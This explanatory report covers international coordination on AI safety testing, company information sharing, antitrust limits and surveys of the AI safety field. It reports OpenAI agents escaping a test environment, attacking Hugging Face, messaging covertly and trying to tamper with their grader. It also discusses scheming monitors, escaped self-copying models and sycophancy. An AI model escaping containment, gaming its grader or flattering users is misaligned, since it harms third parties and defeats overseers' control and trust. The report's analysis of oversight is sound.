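Baek and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard it is to reproduce results. That is true of Model B on Singapore's jobs, but in the other five rows the institutes' results were within five percentage points of each other. Even for Model B, the institutes got almost the same results on safety. It handled the data safely in 100% of Singapore's runs and 98.3% of South Korea's. They disagreed about how often it finished the job. A government could therefore have used either result to judge whether Model B leaks secrets, but not to decide whether to use it as an assistant.

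The agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because both institutes used the same model to play the human user and to mark the results. If that model consistently failed to detect some kind of leak, both institutes would have missed it.

### A coordinator but no secretariat

Before the San Francisco meeting, two think tanks advised the network on how to organise itself. The Future Society's *Safer together* (2024) recommended a secretariat to run working groups, organise joint research and manage funding and membership. The secretariat could rotate between countries, which would share the influence but lose experience at every handover. Keeping it in one country would be steadier but might look biased. An organisation such as the OECD could host it instead, which would bring in more countries but slow decisions down.

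CSIS was more concerned with goals. It wanted a few projects with deadlines, meetings about every six months and, in time, more say for the members that contributed most, which it expected to mean American and British leadership. It also thought that selling AI would be needlessly expensive if ten governments each defined "safe" differently. Microsoft paid for the paper and would save money if governments agreed on a definition, but the argument is still reasonable.

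The network has adopted parts of what CSIS proposed. It has a list of priorities, though without deadlines, and its coordinator does some of a secretariat's work. Britain has led the network, but the United States largely has not, although CAISI hosted the meeting in San Diego. The guidance on testing that CSIS hoped for in the medium term took about 20 months.

Governments divide the work project by project, and no institute has permanent charge of a subject such as biological weapons. In the third exercise, Singapore led the tests of fraud and leaks, Britain led the hacking tests, and other institutes handled translation and marking in the languages they knew. In 2026 three members each took on a question the San Diego meeting had left open. Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, Canada about what evaluators should publish, and France about what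 to test when money and time are short.

*Safer together* also suggested mutual recognition, where every member would accept a test carried out by any one of them. This would spare companies from repeating tests, but the joint exercises are a strong reason to wait. In 2024, mutual recognition could have led members to accept a maths score that was six points too low because of a setting nobody had mentioned.

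The members now agree on some principles, such as publishing methods in enough detail for others to repeat a test and stating how uncertain the results are. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the members could not agree on how flexible a standard template for test reports should be. This matters because a common template would have included Singapore's answer limit.

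### Two attempts at a shared scientific picture

Test results are more useful to governments that understand what they imply, and two documents are meant to help with that. One is the International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Britain's November 2023 AI summit commissioned. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs it. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD nominated people to advise on it, but the writers decided what went in.

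This lets the report record disagreement that a text negotiated between governments might have played down, though it doesn't tell ministers which experts to believe. For example, the 2025 edition says that some experts find it implausible that people could lose control of AI, others think it likely, and others consider it fairly unlikely but serious enough to prepare for.

The Singapore Consensus began at a conference in Singapore in April 2025, where more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China, discussed what safety research was needed. It sorts the work into assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of systems already in use. It collects priorities that most participants could support, so it mostly leaves out their disputes. It also points out that competing companies or countries can share some safety research without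 giving away an advantage, much as aircraft makers share what they learn from accidents.

It is hard to show that either document has changed what a government did. The clearest sign of influence is in California, where the experts whose advice shaped SB 53 grouped AI risks much as the International AI Safety Report does. Bengio, who chairs the report, also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice. The report's influence on the code is hard to separate from his own, since he might well have given the same advice without it.

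### When the White House asked companies to wait

Shared methods and a shared reading list don't help an institute that can't access the model. *Safer together* warned in 2024 that institutes should not rely too heavily on one another, because a political shift could end their cooperation. In 2026, a political shift nearly ended it.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only, and the British institute had not tested it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

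Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give the British institute new models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior official said the US government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg.

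This was a request, though people have called it a block, and none of these accounts mentions a legal order. It would still have been hard to refuse, because earlier in the year the government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

The official reason makes some sense. A model that is good at finding flaws in software will find them in American government systems too, and it is safer to fix those flaws before more people can use the model. But the official also said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", which is hard to reconcile with the British test of GPT-6 Astra unless the Americans had finished with that model first. It is also unclear whether the request explains the missing Mythos test. Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

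The administration soon reversed the request, the Telegraph reported on Sunday 11 October. Reuters relayed the report in *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, published by The Business Times. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in a speech that the institute would be able to test the most powerful models before release. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, while Narayan credited conversations between ministers and technology executives at a recent summit with King Charles.

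It is unclear how much testing the institute lost. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, while the request was apparently in force, but ITPro could not get either company to confirm that it had held its models back. British officials played down the effect throughout. Narayan was franker when Bloomberg asked whether the new arrangement would last, saying in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

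This problem had never come up in the joint exercises. The named models, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, were already available to anyone, and Singapore and South Korea also used generally available models. Ten institutes can practise together on such models for years without finding out whether they could examine a dangerous model together before its release.

### Partnerships and the Paris Call

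Smaller agreements may be more durable. Britain and Canada set up a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024, before the network existed, and have since renewed it. Canada's institute also backs the Alignment Project, and both countries took part in the second and third joint exercises. The partnership can't give either country access to American models, since neither controls the companies that make them.

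The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched at an online meeting on 9 November 2026, brought governments and developers into agreement. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the companies commit to disclosing known risks and planning ways to shut a model down. Evaluations should cover misuse and loss of control, and non-sensitive results should go into a public directory. If companies add their results, the directory would help institutes that don't have their own access to the models.

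Six countries signed the call, including France and Canada. The Next Web reports that ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, while Libnanews mentions seven that took part, so some may have signed separately. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call has no timetable, no penalties and no common limit on risk, and it promises outside testing only "where appropriate", the same escape clause the network's members gave themselves in 2024. The companies that signed could keep every promise in it and still decide which models an institute sees.

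### Should governments repeat each other's tests?

CSIS saw removing duplicate research as one of the main reasons to have a network. This is clearly right for some work. For example, Canada had people who could judge an agent's Farsi, so nine other governments would have gained little by finding their own.

It is less clear whether governments should divide up tests of dangerous abilities. Singapore found its mistake in 2024 because two other teams had run the same maths problems. If the network had assigned mathematics to Singapore alone, everyone would have used the wrong figure. But a second test helps only if it doesn't share the first one's faults.

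Institutes can easily lose independence without meaning to when they share tools. South Korea built its system for the 2026 test on Inspect, software from the British institute, and the hacking tests in the third exercise used an American version of one benchmark. Good shared tools save small institutes months of work, but a bug in one would affect every institute that uses it.

Besides taking staff time, repeating a test uses up some of the period before a model's release when outsiders can examine it, which may be only a few weeks. More tests also produce more false alarms. If two institutes each wrongly raise an alarm 10% of the time, independently of each other, at least one of them will do so 19% of the time. When their results differ, somebody has to work out which is right. The American, British and Singaporean teams needed weekly meetings and access to each other's code to settle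 a disagreement over a school mathematics test.

Singapore and South Korea agreed on the tasks and on what counts as a pass, built the rest separately, and compared results. This is probably the best compromise so far, though using two different models to do the marking would improve it. It costs about twice as much as a single test, so it makes most sense where missing a danger could do great harm, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on power grids. A second institute that can run such tests also offers some protection if a government cuts off the first, provided that the second doesn't depend on the same government for its models.

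## What do AI companies tell one another about safety?

A government institute that tests a model early still sees only what the company gives it. The company also has models it hasn't announced, internal safety tests, and records of what went wrong in training. Other developers could use much of this, because they build similar systems in similar ways and are likely to run into the same faults.

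An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how much outsiders depend on AI companies for information. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped a closed environment while being tested on a benchmark named ExploitGym. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to tamper with the system grading them. About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model, which no outside tester could have examined beforehand. Hugging Face could see the attack on its own systems, but if the agents had attacked only OpenAI, everyone else would have had to wait for OpenAI to tell them.

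### Why companies hold back

Sharing safety results can give away trade secrets. If a company reports that a certain training method made its model deceptive, its rivals learn which method it was using. Details of a security flaw can help criminals, and an incident report can become evidence in a lawsuit. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, which gives cautious company lawyers another reason to advise against sharing.

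Each company may also prefer to learn about other companies' incidents without reporting its own. Suppose five companies each have one serious incident a year. Reporting it costs a company $10 million in lost business but saves each of the other four $5 million. If all five report, each gains $20 million and loses $10 million, so they are all better off than if nobody had reported. But a company that keeps quiet while the others report gains the $20 million and loses nothing. The others can't easily tell whether it has had no incidents or is hiding them.

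Governments can add to the secrecy. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in August 2026 the White House discussed its framework for vetting new models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but had no plans to publish it. The companies in those discussions could see how the government meant to judge their models, but the framework was not available to outsiders such as a university group that wanted to design a better test.

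### The Frontier Model Forum and the cross-tests

The Frontier Model Forum is the main standing channel between the companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. They do this privately, which makes sense for a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, but outsiders can't tell how often the members warn each other.

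The Frontier Model Forum's grants are easier to follow. The forum announced that its AI Safety Fund had given more than $5 million to 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. One project, at Apollo Research, was to build monitors that check AI agents for signs of scheming. Every developer could use such a tool, but a grant to an outside group doesn't reveal what has gone wrong inside the companies that helped pay for it.

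OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models were already on sale, but each company relaxed some safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Both published their findings that August.

OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of how often models make things up. Its own o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to break their safeguards. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated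 users with dangerous requests, including some about biological weapons. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, telling users what they wanted to hear.

These results aren't a fair ranking, because each company had built its tests around its own models. That also makes them useful, since a developer tends to test for the faults it already expects, and a rival expects different ones. But the exercise didn't cover unreleased models or past incidents, so it left out much of what only the companies know.

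Published incident reports provide some of this information, and anyone can read them, including companies outside the forum. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that accidents were unavoidable and that the industry should have "a great culture of transparent reporting about them", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. A company still chooses what to include in a voluntary report and when to publish it. Reports under California's law go to state officials, who may learn things that other developers don't.

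Safety news is also hard to separate from business news. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, and stopped work for a time on its next model, Astra. These decisions showed other developers how seriously OpenAI took the failure, and also that a competing product might be late.

### What the White House accord changed

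On 29 September 2026 President Trump published an accord on AI safety with six companies. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, though some accounts list SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The companies agreed to four voluntary steps. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord also provides for regular meetings but creates no new legal duties, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

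The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Step | What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
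| Internal monitoring | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External audit | Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board oversight | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying the controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", which is a fair description of what happened to Hugging Face.

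Each of the four steps takes place inside a single company. If Google's auditor finds a fault that Anthropic's models probably share, none of the steps requires Google to tell Anthropic. Companies could share such findings at the regular meetings. At the December meeting, the companies and officials repeated one shared judgement, that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. It would be a small extension for the auditors to compare their findings there too, after removing anything commercially sensitive.

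### Where antitrust law draws the line

The accord did not settle what the companies may legally say to each other. About a week later, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow development together. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, called the request "moat-digging." He suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the largest companies from competition. Ferguson is also a vice-chair of the AI task force and attended the December meeting.

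AI companies probably don't need an antitrust exemption to share most safety information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement in which the two antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, such as the signs of an attack and ways to stop it. The statement did not cover prices, output, customers or strategic plans. By analogy, two AI companies could tell each other about a trick that gets past their safeguards, but discussing when to release their next models would be much harder to defend.

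The Justice Department was considering new guidance in September, and the head of its antitrust division offered to meet with any leading AI company that had a concern. But guidance only describes what the agencies intend to do. Courts may find it persuasive, though customers can still sue.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly supported him the same day. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a lawsuit in California on behalf of all paying subscribers, accusing the companies of an illegal agreement that would make the subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs also cite a July statement by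 AI company employees, who wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

The plaintiffs object to companies slowing down together, not to one company slowing down by itself. The evidence that Huamani describes consists of public statements. These statements showed each company that its rivals were willing to slow down, and the plaintiffs treat them as proof of a deal. A company that wants to coordinate a slowdown therefore has a legal problem, even if its reasons are public.

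Amodei had foreseen this and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. The Los Angeles Times reported that Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. They may both be right, since a waiver makes more sense for talks about the pace of AI development than for incident reports and joint tests.

If AI companies agreed to slow down because their products were dangerous, a court could reject that as a defence under antitrust law, even if the danger were real. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the views of unnamed antitrust experts, most of whom opposed an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. One cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued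 that cheap bids would lead to unsafe work, but the court refused to accept this as a justification.

### Planning for the next failure together

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Isaak Mengesha (2026), a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written much less about how they would coordinate with other companies, cloud providers and governments if prevention failed. One of his examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to make itself smarter. It is unclear how dangerous this would be, and the policies he examined have no plan for it, so the people who had to respond might be discussing it for the first time.

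METR's list of common policy elements includes nothing on joint action, which supports Mengesha's view. Mengesha did find one rule that depends on what other companies do. Anthropic had noted that it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without them. The promise and its condition are clear, but the rule allows Anthropic to respond to a rival's carelessness with weaker safeguards rather than stronger ones.

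He expects companies to keep spending too little on preparation because everyone benefits from it, but only the company that keeps staff on standby or slows a release bears the costs. A company that writes down exactly when it will act also has less room to bargain with regulators and rivals later. False alarms will lead people to ignore a trigger that is set too low, while one set too high will miss real harm. Someone then has to keep the warning system up to date, possibly for years in which nothing happens.

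Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players can avoid a disaster if together they pay enough. When they don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among players who want to cooperate and understand the stakes. He attributes this to each player's doubt that the others will pay. He expects AI companies to behave similarly, because they disagree about where the dangerous thresholds are and can't see how their rivals would respond.

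His remedies come from fields with more practice at emergencies:

- Commitments made in advance: international health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time.
- Shared protocols: the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard way of classifying nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to argue about terms during one.
- Standing venues: the United States assigns a lead agency to each kind of critical infrastructure, which keeps a permanent channel open to the companies that run it.

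For AI, he proposes a public registry of plans. A public authority would run it, and an independent panel would write scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure companies and government agencies would each file what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A developer might plan to deal with an escaped model by asking a cloud provider to shut down the servers running it, while the provider plans to wait for a court order. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but someone who read both would notice the problem before the model escaped.

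To stop companies from filing plans they don't mean to follow, Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with government contracts or access to public computing power. Companies could also put up money they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions they had set were met. Some filings would be shared only with those who need them, since a full set would help an attacker.

By late 2026 the companies had some of this. The forum and the accord's regular meetings are standing venues, and California's reporting deadline is a commitment of sorts, though to the state rather than to other companies. The accord's four steps are mostly about preventing failures and checking for them, and none specifies whom a company should call, or what other companies should do, if its agents break into another organization as happened at Hugging Face. The gap that Mengesha describes is therefore narrower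 but still there.

It is less certain that his registry would close it. His case rests largely on comparisons with nuclear power and disease, where people usually agree on what counts as an incident. He acknowledges that AI harms are harder to define and that the older systems took decades to build trust. A joint drill would be an easier first test. The six companies that signed the accord could spend a day responding to a simulated escape and see whether their plans conflicted.

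### Inspections and an incident registry

Other proposals would give the companies a reason to be more open now. One would use a prize to encourage AI companies to inspect each other. In the earlier example, where reporting an incident cost a company $10 million, a prize worth more than that would make openness the better choice whatever the others did. Rivals would also be knowledgeable inspectors, since they have struggled with the same problems. But they would see each other's secrets, and two companies that expected to inspect each other again might agree to be lenient.

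Independent evaluators would avoid some of this. In his September essay, Amodei proposed placing outside groups such as METR inside the companies, with access like an employee's. If the same group worked in two companies, it could recognise a fault that both had without showing either the other's code. It would still need permission to tell them about the fault, and a company's lawyers might strike that permission from the contract.

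In October 2026 a group of scientists called for a registry of AI incidents, which, unlike Mengesha's registry of plans, would record what has already happened. Its value would depend heavily on whether reporting was compulsory. If it was voluntary, the careful companies might report the most incidents and so look the most dangerous. Compulsory reporting would remove the advantage of staying silent, at least for incidents that somebody could later discover. Keeping company names confidential would make reporting less damaging to companies, and other developers could still learn which fault to look for. But the public could not tell which company kept having accidents, so the registry might have to give regulators the names.

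### Could safety talks become a cartel?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want to set standards together through a planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Hassabis had proposed in July that such a body should test the most powerful models before release and get most of its money from the industry. The three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The brokers' authority, by contrast, answers to a federal regulator.

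Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to his largest competitors writing them. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar worries among lawmakers and regulators, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The rules could hurt smaller competitors even if the companies are sincere. A compulsory $20 million test would cost 0.1% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million.

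Defenders of safety cooperation can reply that most of it doesn't restrict competition. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to work together than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Mondaq reports that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks genuine safety work needs no exemption. A warning about a newly discovered flaw, for example, leaves every company free to build and sell what it likes, and may help small developers with few safety staff the most.

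That reply works well for incident reports, joint tests and emergency plans, but much less well for agreements about pace or standards that three companies write for everyone. Those agreements and standards need a public body that can reject them, and smaller developers need a part in drafting them. On the other matters, the companies could answer much of Gomez's charge by sending Cohere the same warnings they send each other.

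## What do maps of the field show, and what do they miss?

Since 2023, people in AI safety have made several maps of the field to help others find out which organizations exist and whom to contact there. A company needs this information before it can warn another company about a fault, as does a funder looking for a second group to support or a graduate looking for a job.

Some maps list organisations, with a line or two on what each one does. Others classify research by topic or by the problem it is supposed to solve. Almost nobody has tried to make a map that models how the actors affect one another, which a reader could use to work out what would happen to a training programme if its main funder closed.

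### Lists of organisations

The best-known list is the AISafety.com map, which began in 2023 with a bounty paid by Nonlinear, a small nonprofit. Its maker knew of no plan to fund it afterwards, according to *aisafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*. It listed 247 actors by a December 2024 count. The current version, announced in *Map of AI Safety v2*, has 16 categories, including advocacy, funding, governance and podcasts. It also has a "graveyard" for projects that have ended, and readers can submit corrections.

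Some of the map's descriptions were out of date in March 2026. It listed the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the second-largest funder in AI safety, but by estimates in Manifund's funder bulletin, Longview Philanthropy gave nearly twice as much in 2025. It listed the Astralis Foundation's giving as $25 million a year, which may once have been right but is a quarter of what the foundation expects to give in 2026. A charity could still find both funders on the map, but it might misjudge which to apply to first.

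It is hard to tell from a list how much an organisation does. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by a contractor who surveyed the field for MATS Research, describes many websites that someone started with enthusiasm and never updated. The contractor first gave Legal Safety Lab as an example, then heard that it might be working quietly. The website of the Alliance for Secure AI Action looked much the same, but the group has nine staff and launched a six-figure advertising campaign in 2025. The AISafety.com map lists both under "advocacy", with one sentence each.

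The map also leaves out most of the people who decide what becomes law. *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape* is an attempt to add them. It covers 12 kinds of actor, including congressional offices, chipmakers, investors, unions and journalists, and aims to show where each stands on questions such as how far government should regulate AI. Someone drafting a bill would find this more useful than a name and a description, because they need to know who will oppose it.

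In spring 2026 this policy map was still a test version that asked readers to suggest entries. Its makers hope to build a new alliance for governing AI, so they may pay more attention to possible allies than to opponents. Entries can also go out of date quickly, because a senator's view of a bill can change in a week. A campaigner who relies on an old entry could go to the wrong office.

### How many people work on AI safety?

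The most detailed public count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many full-time staff each had working on safety. The total for September 2025 was about 1,100 people, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other work, up from 400 in 2022.

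The totals are slightly inconsistent. The rows of the technical table add up to 629 people, including 25 at organisations that have closed or stopped technical work, but the table's stated total is 645. Another version of the post gives 620 active technical staff instead of 604.

Readers found larger errors, both undercounts and overcounts. McAleese listed 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but someone who works there estimated 18. He listed 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member of staff thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Several Chinese groups were missing. He listed 10 staff at the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the MATS contractor describes as a network with no staff.

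Company staff make a bigger difference to the total. McAleese counted 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, plus 10 policy staff at each of the last two. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports a 2026 count by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 safety staff at those three companies and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. Using Glass.ai's figure for these companies would raise McAleese's total by about a quarter.

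The three larger companies told the columnist who commissioned the count that it was too low, but declined to give their own figures. Anthropic's explanation was that safety work is part of all its main teams. This is convenient for Anthropic, but it does make safety researchers hard to count. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is also making a product that customers will buy, and could reasonably be included or left out.

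| Source | Who is counted | People |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese | Staff at organisations identified as doing safety work | About 1,100 |
| Glass.ai | Safety staff at four AI companies | 373 |
| Arb Research | People adjusting models' behaviour after initial training, mostly at companies | More than 500 "in some sense" |
| Ryan Kidd | Full-time staff in the whole field | 2,000–4,000 |

The figure from Arb Research, a research consultancy, covers only one approach to safety, yet it is not far below McAleese's total for all technical research. Ryan Kidd of MATS gave McAleese some of the data on organisations, so even people who share data can produce estimates that differ by a factor of two or more.

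Counting staff at safety organisations also misses researchers who work elsewhere. A survey of papers accepted by three leading machine learning conferences in 2026 classed 999 as AI safety. Of the 954 whose full text was available, only 150 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. The true number of linked papers is probably higher, since the survey could miss an acknowledgement in an appendix. But a university group that publishes in the field can easily be missing from every list if it never calls its work "AI safety".

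MATS has attempted the fullest count of the field so far. In spring 2026 its contractor tried to find every AI safety organisation and estimate each one's staff size and annual spending, almost entirely from public information. MATS planned to publish a formal report later in the year but does not appear to have done so by early December.

The contractor's notes show why it is difficult to add up staff across organisations. One man held senior positions at four of them, so a simple headcount would include him four times. He held so many because he had funded many safety groups and often became an adviser or leader there. Contractors often go uncounted, including the one who did the survey. Non-Trivial, a programme for young researchers, devotes an estimated 10–25% of its money and effort to AI risk, so someone has to decide what share of its staff to include.

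Spending can also be counted more than once. Suppose a foundation gives $1 million to an intermediary, which passes it all to a research group. If a census adds up what all three spent, it will show $3 million, although the money paid for only $1 million of research.

These figures soon go out of date. McAleese estimated that the number of technical staff was growing by 21% a year. At that rate, a count that was exactly right a year ago would now be 17% too low. The MATS survey ended just before a large increase in funding, so its results may need updating before anyone outside MATS sees them.

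### Classifications of research

Arb's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety 2025* sorts research by approach. It is the third in an annual series, and Coefficient Giving paid for it. The reviewers went through every alignment preprint they could find, all the posts on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter, and organised about 800 links. They spent only about two hours on each entry and were not specialists in most of the subjects.

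A typical entry explains an approach's theory of change, or how the work is supposed to make AI safer. It may also name researchers, funders and critics, and state how bad a situation the approach is designed for. For example, the review describes AI control, which tries to get useful work out of models that may be plotting against their developers, as designed for the worst case. It describes adjusting a model's behaviour after its initial training as designed for an average case, and lists among that approach's assumptions that models find it hard to deceive people without practice.

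A funder supporting five approaches could use these labels to check whether all five assume that models are basically cooperative. If they do, they might fail together. The review doesn't make this check for the whole field, but it provides much of the information needed.

The gaps in Arb's review are mostly deliberate. Arb left out security, policy and misuse, and used only public information. The reviewers also tried to include early ideas, but admit that they mostly captured problems people can already write papers about. A new idea that a few researchers are discussing in a private document would probably not appear, even though others could most easily join the work or avoid repeating it at that stage.

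A 2026 genealogy of the field records 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as foundings, papers and grants, and connects them to 129 actors and 18 research directions. The compiler gives a source and a confidence level for each event. Philosophy and strategy fall from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rises to about 60%.

The genealogy also shows how a research direction can seem to disappear when it has only changed its name. The last recorded event for reward modelling, which trains a system to predict what people will prefer, was in 2017. The work continued as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the number of papers on that subject rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. A funder who searched only for the old name might think the work was neglected.

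Some of its other findings depend heavily on which events the compiler recorded. Its conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 and dominated from 2024 onwards is unreliable because the compiler's records omit so much philanthropic money. They list only about $335 million in grants from all funders for 2024 to mid-2026, which is less than Manifund's estimate for Coefficient alone in 2025.

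The same problem affects its claim that interpretability gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as the field's roughly $1 million in grants would predict. The $1 million leaves out what companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend on their own interpretability teams. A funder who took the ratio as evidence that interpretability is short of money could easily be wrong.

*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Pranjal Garg, 2026) classifies the projects offered by four training programmes. The project descriptions show what mentors want newcomers to work on, which may differ from what the mentors themselves are doing.

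### What a list would hide

A map of interactions would need to show what passes between organisations as well as what each one does. An imaginary example could have five actors: a foundation, a training programme, a testing nonprofit, an AI company and a government institute.

- **Money:** the foundation pays for the training programme and the nonprofit.
- **People:** the nonprofit's senior researchers mentor the programme's 20 trainees, and it hires ten of them each year.
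- **Access:** the company lets the nonprofit test models before release, but does not give the institute access.
- **Evidence:** the nonprofit sends its results to the institute. It also sends them to the foundation, which uses them to decide whether to renew its grant.

If the company withdraws access, the institute immediately loses its only information about unreleased models. The nonprofit has less to show the foundation, which cuts the nonprofit's grant a year later. The nonprofit then stops hiring and lets some of its mentors go. The training programme still has its own grant and has never dealt with the company, but half its graduates have lost their likely employer. A list of the organisations would not change unless one of them closed.

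To protect itself, the institute might also get evidence from a university group. But if that group depends on access from the same company, the institute could lose both sources at once. A list of testers would miss this risk unless it recorded who gives them access.

Real arrangements are often hard to place on a map of the field. In 2026 OpenAI set up a safety fellowship for outside researchers (Help Net Security, *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, 2026). OpenAI supplies stipends, computing support and mentors, while Constellation, a nonprofit in Berkeley, provides desks. Fellows get credits to use OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems, and each is expected to produce substantial work, such as a paper or a dataset. A map might list a fellow under OpenAI, under Constellation or not at all, depending on who made it.

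A list also shows little of what happens when people change jobs. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, names several outside experts who had recently joined AI companies. One was Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who helped measure the divide between safety and ethics research and has now moved to Google DeepMind. A list would show only her new affiliation, while a model of the field would also show that Google DeepMind has gained someone who knows both sides of that divide and that the public may have lost an independent critic.

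Some of the data for such a model already exists. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes a dataset of more than 600 people who have completed fellowships, and suggests using it to find out which programmes lead to jobs at which companies. The dataset covers programmes very unevenly, with over 200 people from MATS and 11 from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It also can't show whether fellowships caused people to get jobs or merely selected people who would have got them anyway.

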